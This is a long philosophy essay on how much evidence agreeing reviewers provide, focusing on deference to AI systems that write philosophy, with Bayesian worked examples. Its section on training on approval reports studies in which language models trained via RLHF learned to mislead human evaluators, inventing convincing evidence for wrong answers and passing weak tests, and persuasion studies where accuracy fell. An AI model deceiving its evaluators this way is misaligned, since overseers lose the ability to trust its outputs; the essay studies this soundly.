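Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but he denies that non-independent opinions never add anything. He argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are unconvincing, and he thinks the point also matters for how we should treat rumours. A follower's opinion can plausibly add something in at least one way, because followers often choose whom to follow. Suppose half of David's colleagues are like the imagined reviewer and the other half endorse arguments by tossing a coin. David, who has known them for years, follows the good ones 80% of the time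 and the coin-tossers 40% of the time. Organisers who can't tell which kind of colleague Anna is get a ratio of about 1.4 from her endorsement alone. When they learn that David has followed her, the ratio rises to about 1.6, even though he hasn't read the argument.

Goldman could answer that this David isn't a non-discriminating reflector, since he is more likely to follow Anna when she is right. That seems correct, and it means fewer followers fit Goldman's description than one would first think. But David's agreement adds only a little evidence, all of it from what he knows about Anna, and it adds none if the organisers already have her track record.

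Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), defends counting followers on broader grounds. A person who relies on someone else can still use her own judgement by considering whether the source is reliable, watching for reasons to doubt what she hears, and taking responsibility for the belief she forms. Lackey argues that numbers do matter when people depend on others in this way. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, review this debate and ask what it implies for a novice who defers to an expert on the majority side.

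Lackey is surely right that David's agreement with Anna is better evidence if he would have objected to an odd answer than if he would have repeated anything she said. Her view leaves open how much better. If ten philosophers each vet Anna conscientiously and then accept her word, the organisers have ten pieces of evidence that she is trustworthy, but still only one check of the premise that a claim outlasts its holder.

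### Two students of one teacher

In a harder case for all of these views, nobody follows anyone else. Elena and Felix had the same doctoral supervisor. Years later, in different countries, each receives the essay on promises, tests its second premise against examples as Anna did, and endorses the argument. Neither knows that the other has read it.

Felix passes Goldman's test because he isn't reflecting Elena and would have refused if he had found a flaw. But their supervisor may have taught both of them to overlook the same kind of flaw, such as by treating it as obvious that the dead have interests which claims can protect. Suppose that, as a result, Felix endorses 80% of the sound arguments that Elena endorses and 60% of the unsound ones. His endorsement then has a ratio of 80/60, or 1.33, once hers is known. Together they have a ratio of about 2.7, compared with 4 for two unrelated reviewers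 and 2 for Elena alone. Lackey's conditions are also met, since both of them checked responsibly. But two people can check responsibly and still miss the same flaw, so responsible checking isn't enough to make their endorsements count in full.

On Barnett's account, the weight of an agreement depends on whether one should have expected it beforehand. If one could have predicted with certainty that two people, or twenty, would agree, their shared belief is worth no more than one of their beliefs alone. This gives a sensible answer about Elena and Felix. If their supervisor ran a school with a settled doctrine about the rights of the dead, anyone could have predicted that they would agree, and Felix adds little. If the supervisor only taught them to look for counterexamples, their agreement was much less predictable. The account also explains why it would be more impressive if Elena agreed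 with somebody who started from the rival theory, on which a claim requires the power to enforce or waive it.

One might object that people who are very good at something also agree predictably. Nobody expects two accountants who add up the same column to get different totals, yet the second total seems worth having. If each accountant is right 99% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right about 98% of the time. If the second copies the first, they will agree 100% of the time. Independent agreement is predictable but not certain, and the whole value of the second total lies in that gap of two percentage points. The gap should be wider for philosophers, whose agreement is much less certain, but an observer who uses Barnett's account will in practice have to guess how often Elena and Felix would have agreed anyway.

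### What reviewers of AI philosophy have in common

Any group of referees shares a training and a literature. Philosophers who judge an AI's argument share a few further things.

The reviewers all meet the question through one text. Referees of a human author's paper do too, but such a paper usually joins a debate that others have framed differently, and the referees will have read some of those others. A system that produces philosophy on demand can take up a question nobody has discussed, so its essay provides the only framing. If the essay compares promises with debts before it mentions the Sunday visits, every reviewer considers the cases in that order, and the experiments by Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that this will shift many of their verdicts in the same direction. A system that writes quickly could give each reviewer a differently framed version, which would at least keep the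 same opening scene from influencing the whole panel.

The system also learned to write philosophy from the literature that trained the reviewers. An assumption common in that literature is therefore likely both to appear in the AI's premises and to seem plausible to the reviewers. Suppose most of what philosophers have written about promises takes for granted that death releases nobody from a promise. The AI will probably write the same, the reviewers will probably agree, and their agreement will be evidence of what the literature contains. By Barnett's standard, their agreement was predictable before anyone read the essay. The same holds for a human author who has read the same books. But a panel is supposed to supply evidence beyond the fact that the AI proposed the position, and it supplies less if the panel and the AI got the position from the same source.

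Finally, the reviewers may consult a language model. If several of them consult the same one, their judgments have a common cause, even if the reviewers are kept apart.

### Referees who use language models

Philosophers use these systems in their writing. Max Noichl, a philosopher at Utrecht, estimates in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, though the figure varies with the detection software and the threshold for false positives.

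The evidence about refereeing in philosophy is mostly anecdotal. *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, an April 2026 post on Daily Nous, describes a doctoral student whose paper received two reports. One recommended rejection. The other was detailed and rather positive, and AI detectors classified it as entirely machine-written. One philosopher commented that he was 95% sure he too had received an AI-generated report. Another had given Claude Opus 4.6 a rough draft that did not engage with a major literature on its topic. The model missed the problem and called the paper publishable after minor revisions. In October, Weinberg's *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026) treated AI-written referee reports as an established problem in the profession and announced a conference for April 2027 at which journal editors will discuss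 a common response.

Better numbers come from outside philosophy. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector over 10,389 reviews submitted to the management journal *Organization Science* since 2021. By early 2026, more than 30% of new reviews showed some AI use. They also counted words associated with five topics, including theory and data, and compared reviews of the same manuscript while allowing for each reviewer's usual habits. The more AI-written a review was, the more it discussed theory and the less it discussed data. The 118 reviews that were mostly or entirely AI-written also covered a narrower range of topics than the human-written ones.

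One would expect this kind of result if a shared model makes reviewers look in the same places. However, it does not measure whether their verdicts are correlated, since word counts show only roughly what a reviewer attended to. AI-assisted reviews also had no detectable effect on whether the journal rejected a paper. Gartenberg and colleagues think this is probably because editors ignored those reviews or relied on the human reviewers. When endorsements are tallied, no editor discounts the weaker ones.

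A reviewer who has read the essay, reached a verdict and made notes can ask a model to turn the notes into paragraphs without losing any independence. Elsevier, one of the largest academic publishers, now accepts roughly this. In the spring its policy forbade reviewers to use AI even to polish their language. By August, according to *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026), reviewers could use it to improve the clarity and structure of a report they had written themselves, but could not share the manuscript with it. A detector may flag such a report just as it flags one whose author never opened the paper, so organisers can't use detection to decide which verdicts to discount.

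Asking reviewers whether they used AI may not work either, because many authors dislike the practice and reviewers know it. In IOP Publishing's survey of physical scientists, *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), 57% said they would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write a report on a manuscript they had co-authored, and 42% objected even to a reviewer using it to augment one. Sometimes the organisers introduce the common influence. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory's *AI in Peer Review* mentions that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, used AI to suggest revisions to reviewers' reports.

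The models may still review well. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with human reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good, and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. Other comparisons they cite are mixed. For 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, the human reviews raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. But two editors at a cardiology journal preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria, without knowing which reviews were AI-written.

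But a panel's agreement can become weaker evidence when its members all rely on a reviewer more accurate than they are. Suppose a model endorses 80% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones, which gives it a ratio of 4, twice that of any of the ten philosophers. An editor who needs a single report should prefer the model's. But if all ten philosophers consult the model and adopt its verdict, an endorsement from the whole panel still has a ratio of only 4, and it raises the chance that the argument is sound from 20% to 50%. If they had worked without the model and made unrelated mistakes, eight endorsements out of ten would have raised that chance to 93%. If the model they consulted also wrote the essay, even a ratio of 4 is too high, because the panel is partly repeating the opinion it was supposed to check.

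## Deference to a better reasoner and double-counting

Carla endorsed the argument about promises to the dead because she trusted the system that wrote it. If the system reasons better than she does, that may have been sensible. People accept diagnoses from doctors and calculations from engineers on the same basis. But even if Carla should accept the argument, it doesn't follow that the organisers should count her answer as evidence.

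### When it is rational to defer

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines complete deference with probabilities. Someone treats a weather forecaster as an expert if, on learning that the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60%, she puts it at 60% too, and does the same for any other figure and any other claim about the weather. In symbols,

P(H | the adviser has probabilities P′) = P′(H)

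where P stands for her own probabilities and H for any claim in the adviser's field. She is then relying on both the forecaster's information and the forecaster's judgement. A drunk forecaster may have the information and lack the judgement. A sober one may not know that somebody has secretly seeded the clouds. Anyone who does know should adopt the probability the forecaster would have if told, which is P′(H | X), where X is the extra information. Elga calls this treating the adviser as a guru (he doesn't mean Goldman's guru, whose followers believe anything). Readers of an AI's essay can often find out what P′(H | X) is. If Carla knows a counterexample that the essay omits, she can describe it to the system and ask whether the premise survives.

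Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants, we would conclude that she was crazy. We also shouldn't be certain of our own ability to pick good advisers. Elga leaves open how much to trust a given adviser, which he says is a huge question that differs from field to field.

A further problem is that a good adviser may doubt its own judgment. Suppose Carla assumes that a system is the best available judge of arguments about promises, while the system itself is only 70% sure of this. If she adopted all its opinions, she would have to be only 70% sure of her own assumption. The usual repair is to adopt the opinions the system would have if it learned that it was the best judge. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show in *Deference Done Better* that this repair is too weak. In their example there are two possibilities,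 and the expert gives a probability of only 20% to whichever one is actual. Someone who starts at 50% on each can satisfy the repaired rule, but she should not let this expert place her bets.

They propose that to defer to an adviser is to prefer using the adviser's probabilities to using one's own, whatever the decision. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

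E(X | the adviser's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

where E is one's own estimate. It is also equivalent to expecting the adviser's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

Trust of this kind can be limited to certain questions. We might let a forecaster decide whether we take an umbrella, but not whether we throw out old bananas. It also doesn't always require adopting the adviser's probabilities. Suppose half of all arguments on some topic are sound. A system classifies half of the arguments as sound or unsound with certainty, and is always right about them. It gives each of the others a 60% chance of being sound, when the true figure is 50%. Carla shouldn't adopt the 60%, but she will still make better decisions using the system's probabilities than by giving every argument a 50% chance.

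### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

Suppose Carla has read the argument and has a doubt about it. Linda Zagzebski, the main defender of epistemic authority, holds that an authority's belief should replace Carla's own reasons on the matter, so her doubt no longer counts. Zagzebski relies chiefly on an argument from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, which Lackey (2018) quotes and criticises in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. According to Raz's argument, if Carla makes up her own mind and then gives some weight to the authority's view, she will be wrong as often as the authority when she ends up agreeing with it, and as often as before when she still overrules it. She can therefore match the authority's record only by following it every time. Zagzebski also cites an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats always pick green and are right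 75% of the time, while people guess green on about 75% of trials and are right only 62.5% of the time.

Lackey replies that following the authority every time doesn't require replacing one's reasons, since the authority's word could outweigh them. A policy of following the authority except when one is certain that it is wrong would do better still, and applying that policy requires consulting one's other evidence. She also imagines a churchgoer whose pastor, a trusted moral authority, says that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces everything the churchgoer knows about women, she has no basis for recognising that the claim is outrageous. Lackey concludes that experts are advisers, and that we should weigh what they say against the rest of our evidence, as jurors do.

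In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Arnon Keren agrees with Zagzebski that authorities give us reasons that replace our own, but he thinks Raz's argument doesn't establish this. Keren points out that Raz was discussing whether to sell some shares, where the only options are to sell or not. A believer can also suspend judgement. Suppose an authority is right about 80% of arguments and Carla about 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she copies the authority, 20% of her beliefs will be false. If she believes only what they both conclude, she will have a view on 62% of the arguments, and only about 10% of those views will be false. She gets this benefit only if she reaches her own verdict before adopting anyone else's.

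I think Lackey and Keren are right that Raz's argument fails, and the case of a review panel gives a further reason to resist replacement. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, argues that the replacement view works especially badly when a person and an authority already agree. Anna had tested the premise about claims and accepted it. If she then learned that a superior system accepted it too, Zagzebski's rule would require her to rest her belief on the system's word. She would give the same answer on the questionnaire, but she would now have given it even if the premise had failed her test.

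### Deferring on moral questions

Some philosophers object to deferring on moral questions, even to a reliable adviser. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys meat, begins to wonder whether eating it is wrong, and settles the matter by asking a trustworthy friend, who says it is. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says she doesn't understand why. To understand, she would need to be able to explain the reasons in her own words and work out what to think about a similar case. Hills thinks we need this understanding to act well, and that we can't get it by taking somebody's word.

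Sarah McGrath worries about how we would identify the adviser. In a passage that Lackey quotes, she says that experts are easiest to identify where some uncontroversial check shows who is getting things right, and that we have no such check for moral expertise. We can't test a theory about what we owe the dead the way we can check a forecast against the next day's weather. McGrath also argues that a moral belief isn't knowledge if someone denies it and we have no more reason to think that person mistaken than ourselves. If this applied to philosophy in general, it would leave few experts to defer to.

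Paulina Sliwa defends moral advice. She argues that someone who fears that her judgement is biased has no guarantee that further reflection will be less biased. A woman who promised her dying father never to sell his house, and has just received a good offer for it, might do better to ask a friend than to think hard about whether a promise still binds after the person it was made to has died. In response to McGrath's worry, Lackey points out that one side of a dispute may be giving reliable advice even if nobody can prove which side it is. Goldman also distinguishes knowing the answer to a question from knowing the state of the arguments about it. People who disagree about abortion mostly agree on which considerations matter. An AI system could likewise be an expert on the literature about promises without being an expert on what we owe the dead.

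Lackey suggests choosing among advisers partly by how well they explain things, answer questions and respond to our concerns. This is less helpful with language models, which can give clear, patient explanations for wrong answers.

Hills's view is compatible with Carla's belief probably being true, but a panel needs more from its members than true beliefs. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a competent colleague told her so. Matilda may know that he has it, but she can't answer his questions about the diagnosis, and Lackey thinks an expert shouldn't make flat assertions on that basis. Carla's "I accept it" has the same defect. Readers of the results will assume that a philosopher who accepts the argument can explain why debts don't settle the matter.

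### Counting the same evidence twice

The organisers' starting figure of 20% already takes into account that the AI proposed the argument. If Carla would have endorsed anything the system wrote about promises, she is like the follower of Goldman's guru. Her endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the chance that the argument is sound remains 20%.

In probability terms, the AI's proposal "screens off" Carla's endorsement. *Argument Screens Off Authority* explains the idea with a sprinkler that is on for 10% of the night and, while on, makes the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time. If we know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery sidewalk is 9%. If we know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, whether or not it is night. In the same way, the soundness of the argument could affect Carla's answer only by affecting what the AI proposed, which the organisers already know.

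Treating her answer as fresh evidence would be double-counting. If the organisers gave each of ten such answers a likelihood ratio of 2, the same as the imagined reviewer's, they would put the chance above 99%, although nobody had tested a premise.

The same is true if the system deserves Carla's trust. Suppose that 90% of its arguments about promises were sound and everybody knew it. Carla should then be 90% confident in this one, but so should the organisers, both before and after they hear from her. Keren reaches a matching conclusion without probabilities. Someone who tells us that a claim is true can only pass on the reasons she already had, whereas a government that orders everyone to drive on the left creates a new reason to do so. A belief held purely on trust therefore can't be better supported than the belief of the person trusted, so ten philosophers who trust the system have,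 at best, the system's own support for the conclusion.

However, if Carla knows more than the organisers about how the system has performed, her trust is some evidence of its record, just as David's choice of Anna was some evidence of Anna's record.

### When half the reviewers check

Most panels will contain a mixture of checking and deference. Suppose each member has a one-half probability of checking the argument, with the imagined reviewer's success rates of 70% and 35%, and otherwise simply endorses it. Then

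P(endorse | sound) = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85

P(endorse | unsound) = 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.675

An endorsement now has a ratio of 0.85/0.675, or about 1.26, instead of 2. A refusal has a ratio of (0.5 × 0.30)/(0.5 × 0.65). The halves cancel, which leaves 0.30/0.65, or about 0.46, exactly as before. If eight of the ten philosophers endorse the argument and two refuse, the panel's ratio is

(0.85/0.675)⁸ × (0.30/0.65)² ≈ 1.35

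instead of 55. The chance that the argument is sound rises only to about 25%, even if the reviewers who check make unrelated mistakes.

Deference weakens endorsements as evidence but not refusals, because people who defer to the AI never refuse. A refusal must therefore have come from somebody who checked, while an endorsement may not have. One refusal roughly cancels one endorsement when everybody checks, but more than three when half of them defer.

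Eight endorsements out of ten mean little when half of the reviewers defer. If everyone checked the argument, we would expect about seven endorsements for a sound argument and between three and four for an unsound one, so eight would be a clear sign of soundness. With half deferring, we would expect 8.5 for a sound argument and 6.75 for an unsound one, and eight lies between the two.

A panel can produce the same figures even if every reviewer examines the argument. Suppose each reviewer defers to the more capable system half the time when her own assessment is negative. She then endorses 85% of sound arguments (70% plus half of the other 30%) and 67.5% of unsound ones. She is doing roughly what Lackey recommends, weighing an adviser's word against her own evidence, and this may be the best way for her to form a belief. But the organisers have already counted the adviser's word. They need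 to know her assessment before she gave that word any weight, so they should ask for that rather than for what she now believes.

Knowing who checked the argument would also help, because the ratio depends on how many of the eight endorsers did. It is 55 if all eight checked, 1.7 if only three did, and 0.21 if none did. In the last case, a vote of eight to two in favour of the argument is evidence against it.

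### Cascades and repeated opinions

Deference can spread through a panel even if every member is rational and has done some checking. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch describe people who choose one after another whether to adopt something. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not what evidence they had. If the first two adopt, the third should adopt even if her own evidence points the other way, because the two earlier choices outweigh it. The fourth knows this, so he learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him. If the two options start out equally likely to be right, each person's evidence is correct 70% of the time, and people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, about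 a quarter of these cascades settle on the wrong option, however many people are in line.

When an AI with a high reputation wrote the argument, a cascade can begin with the first reviewer. Suppose the reviewers believe that 80% of the system's arguments are sound, and one of them checks this argument and finds against it. Given how often she is wrong, she should lower her estimate of the chance that it is sound only to 65%. If the questionnaire asks whether the argument is probably sound, her honest answer is still yes. Every other reviewer should also answer yes, whatever her own check revealed, so the organisers will receive ten endorsements with a combined ratio of 1, which provide no evidence that the argument is sound. This happens whenever these reviewers initially give the argument more than about a 68% chance of being sound, so a good enough reputation secures the panel's agreement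 whether or not the argument is sound.

In a cascade, people reason correctly from what they can see, and their confidence stops growing because they know that later choices add no information. *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions* (2003), by Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel, models people who talk to one another repeatedly and fail to allow for having heard the same information before. Someone's influence then depends on who listens to her as well as on how accurate she is. Suppose Bernard hears that the argument is sound from Carla, then from a friend of hers, then from a newsletter that quotes the friend. If he gives each report a likelihood ratio of 2, his probability rises from 20% to 67%, though all three reports go back to the AI system. Organisers make the same mistake when they multiply deferential endorsements together.

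### Carrying a record over from mathematics

Carla's trust rested on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and there is a good case for trust on that basis. Mathematicians and philosophers both have to notice hidden assumptions, find counterexamples and keep long arguments consistent. Leibniz, Frege and Russell were very good at both mathematics and philosophy. If a model helped settle a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for more than 160 years, it would be odd to give models from the same company no credit at all when they write about promises.

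The credit is easiest to defend for philosophical questions that resemble mathematics, such as whether a set of principles is consistent, and hardest for a premise like the one about claims.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes that users defer by default to an AI system with demonstrated superiority in a field. He would have them withhold or revisit that deference when the claim lies outside the field in which people have validated the system, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or when the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The argument about promises falls outside the validated field, and competent philosophers reject its crucial premise. So Lange's rule would rarely permit deference on a contested philosophical question, though it often supports deference in medicine or engineering.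 He also warns that users who see a system succeed may assume that it has already considered their own reasons. Carla could easily have dismissed a good objection on that assumption.

A system can work with a proof checker in every branch of mathematics, but no program filters essays about promises in this way. This difference matters because a defender of transfer can fairly ask how wide a field is, given that nobody insists on testing a system on every branch of mathematics before trusting it in the next one. Suppose the system's first attempts at hard proofs are right 5% of the time and Lean rejects all the others. Every proof it publishes will be correct, yet anyone who relied on an unchecked attempt would be wrong 19 times out of 20. The record that might carry over to philosophy is therefore that of the unchecked attempts, which is less impressive and which outsiders seldom see.

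Carla's inference from mathematics to philosophy needs evidence that success in mathematics predicts success on philosophical tasks that experts can score. The ratings that Cooper and colleagues collected could be used to test this. If models that were better at mathematics also came closer to the experts' scores, including on new arguments that they could not have seen in training, the inference would have some support, at least for flaws on which experts agree. Claude Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia is a reason for caution, though it is a single item and the model is old.

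Agreeing with the system out of deference can't supply the missing track record. If Carla accepted its first twenty conclusions about ethics on trust and counted each as a success, she would credit it with a perfect score. Elga describes a similar case, in which two friends who consider themselves equally good at judging horse races disagree about which horse won. It would be absurd for one of them to decide, with no further evidence, that she must be the better judge because her friend got this race wrong.

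Suppose, more cautiously, that Carla thinks there is a 30% chance that the system's skill carries over to philosophy. If it does, 90% of the system's philosophical arguments are sound, and if it doesn't, 20% are. She should then give a new argument a 41% chance of being sound, about double the original figure. This is a reasonable use of the mathematical record, but the organisers can do the same calculation. If they do, and then also count ten endorsements based on it, they have counted the system's work on the Riemann hypothesis as evidence eleven times.

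Philosophers who check the system's arguments could find out whether its skill in mathematics carries over to philosophy. Reviewers who endorse 70% of sound arguments and 35% of unsound ones would endorse about 67 of every 100 if 90% were sound, and 42 if 20% were sound. If half of the reviewers instead endorsed whatever they received, the totals would be 83 and 71, which are harder to tell apart. If all of them did so, the total would be 100 in either case. An endorsement rate that rose from year to year might therefore mean that the system was getting better at philosophy, or that its success in mathematics had led reviewers to stop checking.

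## Persuasive force and soundness

Persuasive force is a text's power to produce agreement, whether or not its argument is sound. Bernard accepted the argument about promises because the bedside scene moved him, and he would have accepted it no matter who had written it. He wasn't deferring to the system, as Carla was, or to his colleagues, as David was.

Persuasive force isn't a fault in itself, because a well-chosen example can make a good argument easier to accept and to check. But if an author can add persuasive force to unsound arguments as easily as to sound ones, it makes endorsements weaker evidence, just as a favourable order of examples does.

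### Training on approval

AI developers have trained language models on human approval for years. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This procedure rewards answers that raters think are right, including wrong ones.

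Of every 100 arguments produced by the AI system described earlier, 20 are sound, 40 have hidden flaws, and 40 have plain flaws. Reviewers endorse 70% of the sound arguments, 70% of those with hidden flaws, and none of those with plain flaws. If training on approval eliminates the plain flaws, it could do so in three ways. The system might withhold those 40 arguments, so that a third of the remainder are sound. It might repair them, so that 60 in 100 are sound. Or it might disguise their mistakes, so that only 20 in 100 are sound. Reviewers can't tell these outcomes apart, because in each case they endorse 70% of what they read, up from 42%. Their endorsements also stop being evidence of soundness in each case, even if the arguments have improved, because P(endorse | unsound) has doubled from 35% to 70%, the same as P(endorse | sound).

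Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for disguised mistakes. They trained small models, of about 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, and to write programs. Both tasks had known answers. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

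After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For faulty programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. An evaluator who accepts 41% of wrong answers can have a discriminating power of at most 2.4, and one who accepts 65% can have at most 1.5. When the trained model defended a wrong answer, it invented more convincing evidence and no longer contradicted itself. Its faulty programs often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

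Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the experiment's code for ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models had never seen the passages. The model being trained saw such short extracts that it usually couldn't have worked out the answer. When they supplied the full text and made some other changes, including using a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice.

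The faulty version may be more relevant to philosophy, though. A reward model that hasn't read the passage can only assess how an argument sounds, and someone rating an essay on whether claims outlast their holders also has no passage to check. The comparison isn't perfect, since a rater can still catch an equivocation or think of a counterexample. But it suggests that training on approval is safest where raters can check answers, which they can't do for conceptual questions.

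Researchers have also tested models that they deliberately made more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. In one test, a reward model trained to predict changes of opinion chose the reply it rated most persuasive from at least 12 candidates at each turn. For open-source models, this raised the average persuasive effect by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Both changes are small, but it is worrying that persuasiveness rose while accuracy fell.

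### Experiments on AI persuasion

Early comparisons with human persuaders gave mixed results. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a preregistered study of 900 people in short debates, found that GPT-4 with access to personal information about its opponents was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage for AI or humans. Newer models do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than that.

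Much of this power seems to come from supplying information. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to focus on facts and evidence, the average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they simply told models to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across the experiments. But the instruction to focus on facts and evidence also reduced the share of accurate claims made by one version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to fabricate evidence didn't make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims.

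Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured whether people agree more often with a persuader who is right. In their experiment with 1,242 participants, some took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money by succeeding. The persuader had to argue for the correct answer on some questions and an incorrect one on others. Quiz takers followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%.

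Claude won more agreement in both directions. Dividing each pair gives a ratio of about 1.9 for Claude and 2.4 for the humans, so agreement with Claude was weaker evidence that the answer was right. Claude's messages were about five times as long as the humans' in total. It also used more words such as "completely" and "totally", the only measured feature of its style that reliably helped explain its advantage.

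People can learn to discount a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they didn't see the answers, the figures were 38% for the assistant that had always been right and 48% for the one that had always been wrong. Philosophers never see the correct answers to the conceptual questions they judge, so they can't learn to discount a bad adviser this way.

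They may be able to use what they already know as a substitute. Some of Liu and colleagues' quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident of a correct answer while Claude argued against it, and afterwards they followed Claude less often. Anna could similarly test the system on what she already knows about debts. This helps only if her confidence is well placed, because a philosopher who is confidently wrong will learn to distrust a system that is right.

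### From lay readers to philosophers

There seems to be no comparable experiment in which philosophers read AI-written philosophy, so nobody knows how large these effects would be for them. Most participants in the existing experiments were members of the public or students, and many discussed political issues or quiz questions. A philosophical essay contains few checkable facts, so a model can't persuade readers by piling them up. An essay also isn't a conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word AI-written message. Philosophers can take a week to assess an essay, and they have practice in finding flaws.

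A panel may be more exposed to AI persuasion than the public in one respect, because its members have agreed to read the whole essay. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects seen in experiments haven't appeared outside them. One plausible reason is that few people will sit through a long, dense political discussion with a chatbot unless they are paid.

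The closest evidence on expert readers comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them reconsider. The physicians' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

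Physicians were much more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they thought at least one source supported it. In those cases, they adopted 77% of the AI's correct answers when they had been wrong, but they also gave up their own correct answer for its wrong one in 15 of 23 cases, or 65%. When they saw no supporting source, they switched in 34% of the cases where the AI was right and 8% of those where it was wrong. They were therefore about four times as likely to switch when the AI was right as when it was wrong if they saw no support, but only 1.2 times as likely if they did. The groups are small, and the researchers didn't assign support at random, so the questions may have differed in other ways. Still, these were experts reading sources in their own field, and a source that appeared to support a wrong answer often misled them.

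Experts don't always defer to AI so easily. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue and then saw AI advice. They replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. But the advice came without an argument, and an argument can persuade an expert.

A philosophical essay could misuse citations in the same way. Suppose the essay on promises cites a respected article showing that debts survive the creditor's death. A reviewer who checks the article will find that it does show this, and may then feel she has also checked the essay's premise about claims in general.

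### Having an answer to every objection

Goldman thinks laypeople can learn something from a debate between experts even when they can't fully follow it. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first has what Goldman calls dialectical superiority, which he takes as some indirect evidence that the first expert knows more. Listeners only have to notice which expert seems to have replies, and don't need to understand the replies well enough to judge them.

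Judging expertise by how well someone answers objections works only if good replies are easier to produce for people who know the subject. Suppose a real expert can answer an unexpected objection smoothly 90% of the time and an impostor 30%. The expert is then three times as likely to give a smooth answer, so a smooth answer is evidence of expertise. If a language model can answer smoothly 99% of the time whether or not its position is defensible, a smooth answer is no evidence that the position is defensible. Goldman warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Coaching a witness takes time and money, though, while a language model can keep answering objections at almost no cost.

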